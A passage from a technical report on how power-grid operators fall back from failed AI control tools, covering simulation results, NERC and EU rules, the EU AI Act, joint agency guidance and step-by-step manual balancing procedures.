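### Tests with learned controllers

The evidence on automatic fallback for learned grid controllers comes from simulations. Zhang's is the clearest test of a switch to a conventional program, and it compared the fallback with the learned controller alone on the 907-node network described earlier. With the stricter threshold, the fallback removed most of the excess cost of broken limits and 90.7% of the shortfall in the controller's reward, which mainly reflects operating cost. However, the conventional program optimised only one time step at a time, so it couldn't plan to save battery energy for the evening. It also relies on measurements of the network's state, so false measurements could cause it to make errors too.

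Malik's shield had a much weaker fallback. When it rejected an action, the controller did nothing for that step. The two-level controller chose from a small set of switching plans and left the safety check to a separate program. The results below are averages, and each run lasted up to 200 steps.

| Simulated grid | Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
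| 14 nodes, after a forced line outage | Learned, no check | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| | Learned, with check | 158 | 114% | 24 |
| | Two-level, with check | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |
| Larger grid, no retraining | Learned, no check | 200 | 88% | 0 |
| | Two-level, no check | 200 | 98% | 0 |
| | Two-level, with check | 200 | 87% | 12 |

On the small grid, the check tripled survival, but the average peak loading was still above the limit. Doing nothing can't relieve an already overloaded line. On the larger grid, the ordinary learned controller survived every step without a check, so those runs give little evidence that the check was needed. The size of that grid is unclear, because Malik gives it 118 nodes but only 59 lines, too few to connect them all. None of the comparisons included a conventional controller.

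The choice of baseline weakens other results too. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) reports that its learned controller reduced voltage violations by roughly 70–90% compared with no intervention. This indicates what the grid would lose if the tool stopped and nothing replaced it. A working fallback would reduce that loss, but the comparison doesn't show by how much.

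*LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* compares how language-model agents check their answers. It rates its own design as having an explicit check that fails safely, and the checks in several others as only partial or implicit. An agent without such a check may pass on a failed calculation as if it were a result.

Researchers have also proposed filters for conventional controls, such as one in *Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) that would change AGC's commands when they threatened to overload a line. Proof that a controller and its filter are safe together is still rare. *Power System CBFs* (2026), a review of mathematical methods for verifying grid behaviour, found that none of the earlier studies had put a real-time safety filter into the control loop and verified the result.

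### When the grid has come to depend on the tool

A simple fallback that worked well before the company adopted the AI tool may fail now if the grid has changed in ways the fallback has never had to handle. If the tool manages congestion well for several years, the company may run its lines closer to their limits, hold less reserve and postpone building new lines.

This has a precedent in conventional automation. Western North America has more than a hundred remedial action schemes, automatic systems that respond to a particular failure within a fraction of a second. These schemes let operators send more power over existing lines. Guttromson and colleagues simulated the loss of 1,400 megawatts of generation in Arizona while the lines from Oregon to California were heavily loaded. A remedial action scheme immediately disconnected 1,000 megawatts of generation on the Columbia River, which kept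 the flow into California from becoming excessive. If operators knew the scheme was out of service, they would have to run those lines 300–400 megawatts lower than planned, a reduction of about 7–9% given the simulated limit of 4,300 megawatts.

Operators can reduce the flow only if they know about the failure and can still reach the power plants, because they have to raise output in southern California and lower it in the north-west at the same time. If the fault that disables the scheme also cuts their communications, the grid stays at the higher flow without the scheme's protection.

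A company can avoid the same problem with an AI tool by keeping the grid in a state from which the fallback can recover it, even when the tool is working perfectly. Suppose the tool can relieve a line within 2 minutes, which would allow the line to run at 97% of its limit. If the fallback needs the full 10 minutes from the earlier example, the line may still run at only 90%. The company loses part of the tool's benefit, but it can regain some by paying for a faster fallback. With the 10-second automatic takeover, the line could run at up to 94.8%.

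That margin needs to be recalculated regularly, because the grid changes even when the fallback stays the same. Malik's and Zhang's experiments can't show how large this problem is, since their simulated grids didn't adapt to the tool before the fallback took over. A more realistic test would let a simulated company reduce its reserves and raise its line flows for as long as the AI tool performed well, before switching the tool off.

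## What grid rules and AI guidance require

Most binding grid rules require companies to perform certain functions, such as checking whether the grid would survive the next equipment failure, and apply equally to AI and conventional software. If a tool fails, the company using it still has to perform the function, often within a fixed time. Rules written for AI are newer. The EU's AI Act is binding, but the part that could cover grid control applies only from December 2027. The most detailed advice on falling back from AI is voluntary and comes from nine government agencies in seven countries.

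### The 30-minute assessment

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States when the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, and companies that break them face fines. Canadian regulators adopt them separately. For example, the current emergency operations standard took effect in the United States on 1 October 2024, but the New Brunswick Energy and Utilities Board's *Reliability Standards* lists 1 April 2025 as the effective date in that province.

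NERC's *TOP-001-6* sets the time limit that matters most when a tool fails, requiring every transmission operator to ensure that a real-time assessment takes place at least once every 30 minutes. The assessment uses current data to evaluate the grid as it is and as it would be after losing a line or generator. IRO-008 sets the same limit for reliability coordinators.

Neither standard prescribes a method. NERC's *Compliance Implementation Guidance Real-time Assessment* (2017), written for earlier versions of the standards with the same 30-minute requirement, lists acceptable substitutes for a failed contingency analysis. A transmission operator can use its reliability coordinator's results if they arranged this beforehand, or it can run a study on a grid model updated with recent data. If it has lost its SCADA data too, it can send staff to selected substations to report instrument readings.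 The operator has to keep logs, recordings or similar evidence that the assessments took place.

The 30 minutes run from the last assessment, even if nobody has noticed that the tool has failed. If the last valid result came at 14:00 and the system operator discovers the fault at 14:20, only ten minutes remain to produce a result some other way. NERC's *Real-time Assessments* (2021) therefore advises companies to decide in advance when to start their alternative method, for instance after 10 or 15 minutes without a result.

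In NERC's *Comments Received 2014-03 TOP IRO October 2014* (2014), one commenter pointed out that companies had two hours to restore their view of the grid after evacuating a control centre, and asked for the same after losing an energy management system (EMS). The standard kept the 30-minute limit, so a company that moves to its backup control centre may need someone else to assess its grid during the move.

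An AI tool can contribute to a real-time assessment, but it is less clear whether it can perform one alone. ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional bodies that monitor compliance, describes the assessment in *Documenting Real-time Assessment Internal Controls* (2020) as a human judgement of what contingency analysis, the state estimator and other sources show. On that reading, an AI tool's message that the grid is secure doesn't count as an assessment until a person has considered it. But TOP-001-6 accepts dated computer logs as evidence, so a company could have complete records even if nobody had read the results.

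TOP-001-6 also requires companies to notify their reliability coordinator and affected neighbours of unplanned outages of monitoring, assessment or control equipment that last 30 minutes or more. They must also give notice of planned outages of any length, and system operators must have the authority to approve them. In 2003, FirstEnergy's support staff restarted a server without telling the operators. Today's standard would have given the operators authority to approve a planned restart, but it doesn't clearly cover an emergency one.

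The links that bring in data from other companies need a backup on a separate route within the main control centre. Companies have to test this backup at least every 90 days and, if the test fails, start repairing it within two hours. These requirements protect an AI tool's data supply, but they don't cover the model that uses the data.

### Bad data, bad analysis and dead alarms

TOP-010 applies to errors as well as outages. Companies need procedures for judging the quality of their real-time data, showing staff that quality and dealing with problems. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020) gives examples of suspect data, such as values outside a set range or measurements that have not updated within a set time. Transmission operators also need criteria for the quality of any analysis they use in real-time assessments. The document's examples of these criteria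 include solution tolerances and mismatches with real-time data.

A learned model that replaced conventional contingency screening would fall under this requirement. A common test for conventional programs is whether the calculation converged on a solution, but that test is no use for a neural network that always returns an answer, so the company would have to choose its own criteria. The model's own confidence figure might satisfy the wording of the requirement, but it would be a poor criterion. It would be better to check the model's voltages against the physical equations or rerun a sample of cases in the conventional program.

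NERC's *TOP-010-1* contains the rule that most directly addresses the alarm failure in the 2003 blackout. The rule, which took effect in 2018, requires a monitor that notifies system operators when the program that processes their alarms has failed. The monitor can be part of the same computer system, since the drafters removed the word "independent", but it must keep working when the alarm program stalls. NERC's *IRO-018-1(i)* applies equivalent requirements to reliability coordinators.

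Suppose a company adds a language model that sorts the alarms and shows only the important ones. The monitor has to report when the alarm program stops, but it won't report a failure if the language model wrongly hides a line trip, because the alarm program is still working. The company could close this gap by treating the language model as part of the alarm program and sending test alarms through both, but the standard doesn't clearly require that.

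### Backup centres, emergencies and event reports

Under NERC's *EOP-008-2*, a company needs a plan for losing its main control centre, and the backup must be fully working within two hours. The plan has to cover data links, voice communications, power supply, security and the tools that show the state of the grid. It also has to state who decides to move to the backup and what staff do during the move. The main and backup functions must not depend on each other. The company has to test the plan every year, running on the backup for at least two hours.

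The backup centre needs enough tools to keep the grid reliable, but the standard doesn't require a copy of every tool. A company could leave its AI tools out of the backup centre, and the annual test would then give the operators two hours of practice without them. If it installs them there and both copies use the same vendor's cloud service, one fault could disable both. Sharing the service would clearly break the independence requirement only if the company needed the tools to comply with other standards.

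EOP-011-4 covers emergencies on the grid itself. Transmission operators and balancing authorities must have plans that include disconnecting customers manually, and quickly enough for the emergency. FirstEnergy would have struggled to do this in 2003. A reliability coordinator that learns of an emergency must notify the other companies in its area and neighbouring coordinators within 30 minutes. *Standards Update* (Coyne, 2026), a presentation for Texas Reliability Entity, gives 1 April 2027 as the date for the remaining provisions, including some on automatic disconnection schemes. An AI tool's failure activates these plans only if it contributes to an actual or expected emergency.

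EOP-004-4 requires companies to report certain events within 24 hours of recognising them, or by the end of the next business day if that is later. One such event is the complete loss of monitoring or control at a staffed control centre for at least 30 continuous minutes. Losing one AI tool while SCADA and the EMS keep working would not meet this threshold. FERC says the reports are meant to help NERC's analysts assess how events affect the grid, so the threshold limits what the analysts can learn about AI failures.

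A new version, EOP-004-5, will not change this, because the revision concerns events at plants connected through inverters, such as solar farms and batteries. NERC's *Board of Trustees Annual Meeting* (2026), the agenda for a meeting on 17 June, listed it for adoption, but it was not among the approved standards awaiting enforcement that Coyne listed in August.

### The European grid codes

Two EU regulations of 2017 contain the corresponding rules and bind transmission system operators directly, without separate national laws. The system operation guideline (2017/1485) requires each operator to run contingency analysis at least once every 15 minutes, twice as often as the American minimum. Operators must also keep their critical tools available, reliable and redundant. These include state estimation, security analysis tools, frequency control equipment, remote switching and links to other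 control rooms.

If such a tool fails for more than 30 minutes, the company's grid is formally in an emergency state, even if every line is within its limits. The company can then use stronger measures from its defence plan if ordinary remedies aren't enough. It must also have a business continuity plan for losing critical tools and review it at least once a year.

The emergency and restoration code (2017/2196) requires the grid company to have a backup control room at a separate location, equipped with the critical tools. The company has at most three hours to move there, and its procedure must cover how staff run the grid during the move. The critical tools in both rooms must be able to run for 24 hours without their normal power supply. The company must test the move every year and the critical tools at least every three years.

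| Requirement | NERC standards | EU grid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Check the grid against the next failure | Every 30 minutes | Every 15 minutes |
| Tool outage with formal consequences | 30 minutes: notify others | More than 30 minutes: emergency state |
| Move to the backup control room | Within 2 hours | Within 3 hours |
| Test the move | Every year | Every year |

Whether an AI tool is critical under the guideline depends on its function. If a learned model is the company's only tool for security analysis, its failure starts the 30-minute clock. If a conventional program performs the same analysis alongside it as a working fallback, the function is still available, so the clock doesn't start and the company avoids the emergency state.

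### The EU AI Act

The AI Act (2024/1689) classes an AI system as high-risk if it is intended for use as a safety component in the supply of electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. An explanatory recital describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but "are not necessary in order for the system to function". One example is a system that monitors water pressure.

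A learned monitor that blocks dangerous switching would probably qualify, but a battery forecast probably wouldn't unless its failure could directly endanger people or property. A balancing autopilot is harder to classify because its failure could threaten the supply, but its job is to run the grid rather than protect it. Providers can claim an exemption for some systems that pose no significant risk, such as those that only prepare material for a human assessment, but they have to document their reasons.

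Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, detect malfunctions, interpret its output and disregard or reverse it. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence, and be able to stop the system in a safe state. For a grid, a safe stop requires something like the gradual transfers described earlier. The company using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

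The Act also requires a provider to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning about it, if a link to the AI system is established or reasonably likely. This rule does not cover near misses or bad recommendations that the system operator rejected.

These requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the digital omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027. A system on the market by then is generally exempt until its design changes significantly. Switzerland is outside the EU, so Swissgrid's autopilot, the most prominent AI tool in active control, falls under the Act only if its output is used in the EU.

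### The joint guidance of December 2025

The joint guidance led by CISA and ASD's ACSC addresses fallback more directly than any of the binding rules. It covers operational technology (the computers that control physical equipment) in all kinds of critical infrastructure. Agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom co-wrote it, as did the FBI and the US National Security Agency.

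The agencies recommend that every process using AI have a failsafe that returns it to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise companies to set the thresholds for withdrawal described earlier, and to add the AI tool's failures to their existing safety and incident procedures, with instructions for bypassing or replacing the tool. The guidance sets no time limit for the switch to conventional automation or manual control.

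The agencies advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because the models can invent plausible facts. Safety here means protection from physical harm to people, property or the environment. Using a language model to choose emergency switching actions would probably go against this advice. California ISO's assistant, which checks maintenance requests before people decide on them, is easier to reconcile with the advice, provided the reviewers check its work.

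The agencies also recommend limiting active control by AI without a person in the loop, since a problem can grow before anyone notices it. If companies followed this strictly, they could not use AI for tasks that are too fast for people. But for active systems, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds or other sensor readings to bring in a person when needed, which is closer to the automatic monitors described earlier.

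The advice on contracts is that companies should ask vendors for the ability to switch off AI features, for versions that work without a constant internet connection, and for a warning if the vendor discovers that the AI can give improper advice. The warning would help with silent failures, because if a vendor found a fault at one grid operator, the others could stop using the tool before it misled them.

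### New York's inventory

On 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered the state's electric, gas and water utilities to describe every use of AI in their operations. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the utilities had 60 days, until 16 November, and must also disclose their AI policies and procedures. The commission will compare these with widely accepted governance frameworks. Its concerns include invented output, configuration errors and "functional brittleness".

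The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026) says utilities must report twice a year and state whether each tool uses classical machine learning or generative AI. As reported, the binding order requires disclosure but sets no time limit for fallback and doesn't require utilities to report each malfunction. It also may not cover the state's most important control room, because the company that runs New York's high-voltage grid is mainly federally regulated.

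An inventory would still help a regulator see which utilities depend on the same suppliers. For example, if six utilities listed the same forecasting vendor, the regulator could ask what each would do during a fault at that vendor.

### Which failures trigger a duty

The grid rules work best when a tool visibly stops and nothing else performs its function, and worst when the tool keeps running but gives slightly wrong advice. Here is how the rules would probably apply to some of the failures described earlier.

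| AI failure | NERC standards | EU grid codes |
|---|---|---|
| Outage screening stops and nothing replaces it | New assessment within 30 minutes of the last; notice if the outage lasts 30 minutes | New analysis within 15 minutes of the last; emergency state after 30 |
| Outage screening stops, conventional program still runs | Possibly a notice after 30 minutes | Probably none |
| Tool relies on a frozen SCADA value | Data-quality procedure, if the value affects the real-time assessment | General duty to keep critical tools reliable |
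| Screening omits a dangerous outage | Analysis-quality procedure, but only if someone detects the omission | The analysis is incomplete, but nothing reveals it |
| Demand forecast is 1,500 megawatts too low | None for the error; reserve and emergency rules apply to the shortage | None for the error; reserve and emergency rules apply to the shortage |
| Switching advice is within limits but leaves little margin | None | None |

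NERC's balancing standards, which apply to the low forecast, require a company to prepare enough reserve to cover the loss of its largest plant. On the invented evening, that rule would not have required a response until shortly after 18:00, about five hours after the last chance to start the steam plants.

A balancing autopilot could also make a serious error without breaking a rule. NERC allows area control error (ACE) to stay outside its limit for up to 30 consecutive minutes. If the autopilot ordered power changes in the wrong direction for 20 minutes before someone stopped it, and ACE then recovered quickly, the company would have complied. If the error broke no other limit, the company would not have to report it under EOP-004-4 either.

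The cause of a wrong AI output can matter more than its effect in deciding whether it must be reported. When a company determines that an attacker has compromised a computer system that performs reliability tasks, NERC's cyber security rules can require a report within one hour. If gradual drift in the model caused the same wrong output, there might be no report. Coyne lists a proposal, out for ballot in September 2026, to change the threshold for cyber incident reports, but the proposal would not extend reporting to ordinary AI errors.

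The AI Act would cover some of these gaps for tools that qualify as safety components. Providers will have to design them for suitable accuracy, monitor how they perform in use and correct systems that don't comply. These requirements could catch consistently bad advice even if no line was ever overloaded, but they won't apply to forecasting or planning tools that fall outside the definition.

### Whether AI needs its own rules

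Supporters of technology-neutral rules can point out that grid companies are already responsible for the result. A transmission operator has to keep flows within limits and can't excuse an overload by blaming its software. NERC's standard doesn't prescribe how to assess the grid, so it already covers learned models. A company that can't trust its AI tool still has to assess the grid another way within the same 30 minutes.

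Rules limited to AI could also miss similar failures in other software. Neither the alarm program that stalled in Ohio nor the first version of TenneT's GridOptions used machine learning, although system operators could rely too heavily on GridOptions' recommendations. Broad definitions can cover too much. New York's covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which could arguably include a conventional state estimator or demand forecast.

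But holding companies responsible for results has little effect before a limit is broken. If an AI tool gradually uses up the grid's safety margin, the company may remain in compliance and learn of the problem only when a line trips. Under current reporting rules, regulators would not have the data to see how often this happens. The expert in Wilden warned that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done, so many companies might be unable to write a useful report even if the law required one.

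CISA and ASD's ACSC add that current AI technical standards are mostly designed for office and business computing. A grid-specific standard is not close. None of the NERC projects that Coyne listed as open in August 2026 was about AI control tools. One deals with cloud services and could affect where such tools run. Another concerns "computational loads" such as data centres, for which FERC wants new standards by the end of 2026. AI matters to that project because it uses a lot of electricity.

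Much of the gap comes from rules that cover the loss of a tool but not its wrong output, so regulators could close a good part of it without mentioning AI. They could extend the quality checks in TOP-010 to any forecast or recommendation that system operators rely on, and require a report when a tool's wrong output leads to a significant action or a near miss. Both changes would also cover conventional optimisation. They would add paperwork and, if the reporting threshold were too low, lead to many reports of minor forecast errors.

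Retraining is the strongest case for a rule about AI itself. It can change how a tool behaves everywhere on the grid without any change to its program code, its displays or the equipment it controls. The operators' authority over planned outages may not help, because a company can replace a model without taking the tool out of service. Such a rule could require the company to tell the system operators about each new model, repeat the fallback test and keep the previous version ready. Repeating the test would matter for a monitor like Zhang's, which needs a new threshold after each retraining.

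## The handover to manual control, step by step

Grid operators have detailed written procedures for losing conventional control-room software. ERCOT's real-time desk manual (2026), in the version effective 1 September, covers the loss of the dispatch program, of automatic generation control (AGC) and of the whole energy management system (EMS). PJM runs the high-voltage grid in all or part of 13 US states, and its balancing manual (2026) explains how staff measure and correct an imbalance. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO), which runs the grid in the east and south of Australia, covers failed dispatch software and missing measurements in *Market Suspension and Systems Failure* (2023).

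The table adapts these procedures to AI control tools. The steps in the second column come from published manuals. The third column extends them to AI, as do the parts of the last column about stopping or restoring an AI tool.

| Step | In published manuals | Extension to an AI tool | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Recognise and announce | Look for stalled or unreasonable results; issue a notice | Name the tool and its last trusted output | Any system operator on shift |
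| 2. Stop the tool | Block dispatch results; put AGC in monitor mode | List its commands still in force; save its inputs | Any system operator on shift |
| 3. Establish the true state | Use separate frequency displays and hand-entered values | Leave out the tool's own estimates | System operator |
| 4. Assign tasks | Separate desks, coordinated by a shift supervisor | One person to investigate the tool | Shift supervisor |
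| 5. Inform others | Hotline calls to plants and transmission companies | Warn other users of the same tool | System operator |
| 6. Widen margins | Watch the remaining reserve; start more plants | Add reserve for the fallback's larger errors | System operator or reliability coordinator |
| 7. Choose the fallback | Another forecast, a recent schedule or one company balancing the grid | Check that it doesn't share the fault | System operator |
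| 8. Return to service | Valid results; cause removed; notice given | Trial without authority, then authority in stages | Shift supervisor, with the responsible engineer |

ERCOT (2025) gives the system operator on duty the authority to act immediately, including by disconnecting customers, without asking anyone more senior. The operator should also be able to stop an AI tool without asking. Restoring the tool should require approval, because restoring it too early can repeat the failure, while an unnecessary stop usually wastes only money and effort.

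ERCOT numbers its steps only for reference, and its system operators may reorder, skip or add steps. If an AI tool is sending harmful commands, the operators should stop it before telephoning anyone.

### Recognising the failure and announcing it

ERCOT's dispatch program normally calculates new set-points for power plants every few minutes. If no new solution arrives for 425 seconds, emergency set-points take over automatically. The system operator tries once to run the program manually. If that fails, the operator calls the service desk and issues a formal notice called a Watch. For automatic generation control (AGC), the only sign of trouble may be a "last cycle" time that has stopped advancing.

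ERCOT's dispatch procedure (2025) also covers cases where the dispatch program keeps running but produces wrong results. If bad input data cause the errors, the system operator switches to the emergency set-points by hand. The results are also invalid when the program that calculates plant limits fails, even though the dispatch program still appears as available. The procedure therefore requires operators to judge whether each solution is reasonable.

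The same approach suits an AI tool, except that the system operator should look at its inputs before running it again. Rerunning a stalled program is harmless if somebody checks the result, but an AI tool that received bad data will probably give the same wrong answer.

Whoever finds the fault should announce it aloud in the control room without waiting to learn the cause. They should name the tool, the last output that people still trust and any work that has already relied on later output. For example, an operator might say that the demand forecast has been unreliable since 14:00 and that the reserve plan made at 15:00 used it.

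Repair attempts also need a time limit. When ERCOT's state estimator or contingency analysis stops solving, the desks and the support engineer have up to 15 minutes from the last good solution to fix it. After that, they notify others and prepare to assess the grid another way within the legal time limit. Repairs to an AI tool should have a similar deadline, or engineers may keep working on it until there is too little time for an orderly handover.

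### Stopping the tool and recording its last commands

While the emergency set-points are active, ERCOT's software blocks dispatch solutions from reaching the plants. If AGC fails and another controller takes over, the system operator puts AGC into "monitor" mode. The manual switch described earlier can do the same to an AI tool, which may keep calculating for the engineers.

Blocking a tool doesn't cancel the commands it has already sent. Suppose that at 18:05 a balancing tool orders 150 megawatts of reserve to start at 18:15, and the system operator blocks the tool at 18:08. The operator expects a shortage of 150 megawatts and orders that amount by telephone. At 18:15 the grid receives 300 megawatts and has a surplus of 150.

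To prevent this, the operator needs a list of every command still in force, showing the plant, the ordered output, the start and end times, and whether the plant has confirmed it. The operator can then keep, change or cancel each one. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's decisions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines, which would make this list quick to produce.

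A tool that only gives advice can also fail partway through a switching sequence. If the operator has carried out three of five recommended steps by then, the grid is in a state that nobody may have planned to keep. The operator should use the conventional power-flow program to test both finishing the sequence and reversing it.

The engineers also need the model version, the inputs and the outputs from before the failure. Someone should save these before a restart, which may erase them.

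### Finding out what the grid is really doing

When the EMS is down, ERCOT's system operators can read frequency from digital wall displays in the control room or from measuring devices at two sites, Taylor and Bastrop. PJM's dispatchers can switch to another frequency source inside the EMS, and they also have a map board. For area control error (ACE), NERC's *Reliability Standard BAL-005-1* requires companies to give operators quality flags that mark missing or invalid data, so operators should check the flags before using the figure.

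When measurements are missing, operators can type in values received by telephone. AEMO's dispatch program gives hand-entered values priority over all other data, including good measurements. This lets operators override a faulty meter, but it can also cause a new silent failure. If an operator enters 300 megawatts for a plant and forgets about it, the program will keep using 300 after the data link recovers, whatever the plant is producing. Every hand-entered value should therefore carry a timestamp, a source and an expiry time.

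Values that the program fills in automatically need the same suspicion. If AEMO's program has neither a hand-entered value nor a good measurement for a plant, it uses the output level it last set for that plant, and it can keep doing so indefinitely. This is usually close enough if the plant follows its instructions. But if the plant trips while its data link is down, the program still includes power that the plant is no longer producing.

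The system operator should therefore call the largest plants and the neighbouring control rooms first. On these calls it helps to give the direction of a flow in words, such as "200 megawatts from us to you". PJM counts power flowing into its area as positive while NERC counts it as negative, so "minus 200" could mean importing in one control room and exporting in the other.

### One person for each task

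ERCOT divides its control room into desks. Its *Shift Supervisor Desk Operating Procedure* (2021) makes the shift supervisor responsible for understanding and coordinating every desk's tasks. After a dispatch failure, the real-time desk calls the companies that schedule power plants, the resource desk posts a notice on the website, and the transmission desk calls the companies that own the lines. ERCOT's *Transmission and Security Desk Operating Procedure* (2024) covers outages of analysis tools in a separate section.

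An AI failure also requires someone to investigate the tool, talk to its vendor and report back. That person should not also be directing the grid. Otherwise, the most experienced operator may spend the next hour looking at log files instead of running the grid.

Only one person should correct the balance. If two operators see a shortage of 50 megawatts and each orders 50 more, the area ends up with a surplus of 50. In a small control room one person may have to do several of these jobs, so the supervisor should decide which to drop first. Questions from the press can wait or go to another department.

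### Informing others and repeating back

ERCOT holds all three main roles in its area, so its system operator doesn't have to call a separate reliability coordinator. Elsewhere, the operator should call the coordinator early, because the coordinator may still have a working view of the grid. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021) recommends that reliability coordinators, balancing authorities and transmission operators develop procedures to cover for one another in this way.

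The caller should explain which functions have failed, which still work, what help the control room needs and when the next call will come. ERCOT also has its staff confirm that the two companies representing its nuclear plants know about a state estimator outage. If the failed tool uses AI, it makes sense to ask neighbours whether they use the same vendor and have noticed anything strange.

When a hotline call goes to many companies at once, one company repeats the message back. ERCOT (2024) has its operators check afterwards, if time allows, which companies were on the line and call any that were missing. PJM keeps satellite links and mobile phones as backups. AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviewed 18 failures in the supply of SCADA data and recommended that companies consider a reliable, independent way to contact AEMO if their own site loses its network.

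Orders to individual plants follow a stricter routine called three-part communication. The system operator gives the instruction, the plant operator repeats it, and the system operator confirms that the repetition is correct or gives the instruction again. Suppose a unit is running at 320 megawatts and the system operator orders it raised to 350, but the plant operator repeats that they will raise it by 50. The system operator can then correct the mistake before the plant operator raises the unit to 370.

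When ERCOT's operators order an emergency set-point by telephone, they give the plant's name, the output in megawatts, the start time and the duration. Stating the final output, such as 350 megawatts, rather than the change also prevents errors from duplicate orders. If two operators each tell a plant to add 50 megawatts, it may add 100.

Repeating an order back catches mishearing and slips of the tongue, but not a wrong decision, because a plant operator can repeat a bad order accurately. The plant operator should therefore also question an order that makes no sense, such as one to reduce output while the frequency is low.

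### Wider margins and the choice of fallback

The fallback will probably be slower or less accurate than the tool, so the grid needs larger safety margins. Suppose a company holds 1,200 megawatts to cover the loss of its largest plant and another 300 for forecast errors. If the substitute forecast can be wrong by 700 megawatts, the total reserve should rise from 1,500 to 1,900. The system operator should order the extra reserve early. They can also lower the permitted flow on heavily loaded lines.

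ERCOT's procedure for switching between load forecasts is the closest published model for replacing a failed forecasting tool. Its program for setting plant limits normally uses an external short-term forecast. If that forecast's error is too high, or a spike in the measurements has distorted it, the system operator checks the recent errors of an internal short-term forecast and switches to it if they are reasonable. If they are not, the operator selects the medium-term forecast. Checking the substitute first is useful because one bad measurement can spoil both short-term forecasts.

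AEMO can fall back on a recently published schedule when normal dispatch is impossible. It treats the schedule as out of date if demand has moved too far from the forecast, or if a plant's status or a grid limit has changed materially. A control room could apply the same tests to an AI tool's last plan, but only if the tool produced that plan before the fault began.

Operators under manual control often don't have to choose the output of every plant. PJM's dispatchers can enter a single number, the load bias, in the conventional dispatch program to compensate for forecast errors or lost inputs. If they believe demand will be 400 megawatts higher than the program's figure, they enter 400, and the program still calculates which plants should provide it. As long as that program works, correcting its input is much faster than telephoning plants, and the calculation still accounts for line limits.

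### Balancing by hand

If the dispatch program and AGC have both failed, the system operator needs to know how many megawatts to add or remove. ACE gives the answer. In the form that PJM's manual takes from NERC's standard, it is

ACE = (NIₐ − NIₛ) − 10B(Fₐ − Fₛ) − Iₘₑ

NIₐ is the actual net interchange, the total flow to neighbouring areas, and NIₛ is the scheduled one, with exports counted as positive. Fₐ and Fₛ are the actual and scheduled frequency. B is the frequency bias, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz that sets the area's share of frequency support. The factor of 10 converts B to megawatts per hertz. Iₘₑ corrects for known meter errors.

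Suppose an area should be exporting 500 megawatts but is exporting 480. The frequency is 59.97 hertz instead of 60, B is −100 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the meters need no correction. Then

ACE = (480 − 500) − 10 × (−100) × (59.97 − 60)
= −20 − 30
= −50 megawatts

The area is 50 megawatts short and must raise its output by about that much. If the frequency hardly moves, exports will then rise to about 530 megawatts, 30 above schedule. The extra 30 is the area's contribution to a grid whose frequency is too low.

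The minus signs are easy to get wrong under pressure. An operator who entered B as +100 would get an ACE of +10 and lower output by 10 megawatts during a shortage. A simple way to catch this is to check the sign of each part separately. Exports below schedule and a frequency below schedule both indicate a shortage, so both parts should be negative.

The operator then divides the 50 megawatts among plants that have spare capacity and can change their output fast enough. Suppose plant A can increase its output by 5 megawatts per minute and plant B by 2. The operator orders 30 megawatts from A, which takes 6 minutes, and 20 from B, which takes 10. After 3 minutes, A has added 15 and B has added 6, so ACE is about −29 if nothing else has changed. Ordering another 29 megawatts would be a mistake, because the plants are already due to add that much. People balancing by hand should keep a written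 record of how many megawatts they have ordered but not yet received, and subtract that amount from the shortfall before ordering more.

PJM describes three ways of controlling the balance. The normal one uses both interchange and frequency, as in the formula. Flat frequency control ignores interchange and suits an area isolated from its neighbours. Flat tie-line control ignores frequency and suits special cases where the frequency is stable and other areas control it. In the example, the operator would see a shortage of only 30 megawatts with flat frequency control and only 20 with flat tie-line control.

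When AGC fails, ERCOT's system operator chooses one company that schedules power plants and tells it to hold the frequency constant with its own fleet. The company needs spare capacity if demand is about to rise, or plants that can reduce their output if it is about to fall, and its plants must be able to respond fast enough. The operator watches how much further the company can raise or lower its output, orders another company's plants to help if necessary, and finally has more plants started or shut down.

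This works in Texas because ERCOT's grid is a separate interconnection, linked to its neighbours only by controllable direct-current links, so its frequency reflects the balance of supply and demand across the whole area. A company inside a large interconnection can't use the method unchanged, because a shortage in its area would barely move the shared frequency.

The frequency display also has to be precise. NERC's standard requires meters accurate to 0.001 hertz. ERCOT's frequency bias is 895 megawatts per 0.1 hertz, so an error of 0.001 hertz changes ACE by about 9 megawatts. A display that rounds to two decimals can be off by up to 0.005 hertz, which changes ACE by about 45 megawatts.

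Plants need instructions for when no set-point reaches them. PJM (2024) tells plants with assigned reserve that, if the electronic set-point is missing or out of date, they should start delivering that reserve as soon as they receive PJM's All-Call message and continue until the dispatcher tells them to stop. One message can therefore bring in many plants, but the dispatcher gets all of their assigned reserve rather than a chosen amount.

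ERCOT's AGC suspends itself if the frequency falls to 59.5 hertz, and it stays suspended after the frequency recovers until a system operator resets it by hand. After a severe disturbance, operators could therefore be without AGC even though the program is working properly.

### Relieving lines and holding voltage

To relieve a line by hand, the system operator needs to know how much each plant affects it. Suppose conventional contingency analysis shows that one outage would put 540 megawatts on a line with a limit of 500. When a northern plant lowers its output by 1 megawatt, the flow on that line falls by 0.4. When a southern plant raises its output by 1 megawatt, the flow falls by another 0.1. Moving 80 megawatts from north to south therefore lowers the flow by

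80 × (0.4 + 0.1) = 40 megawatts

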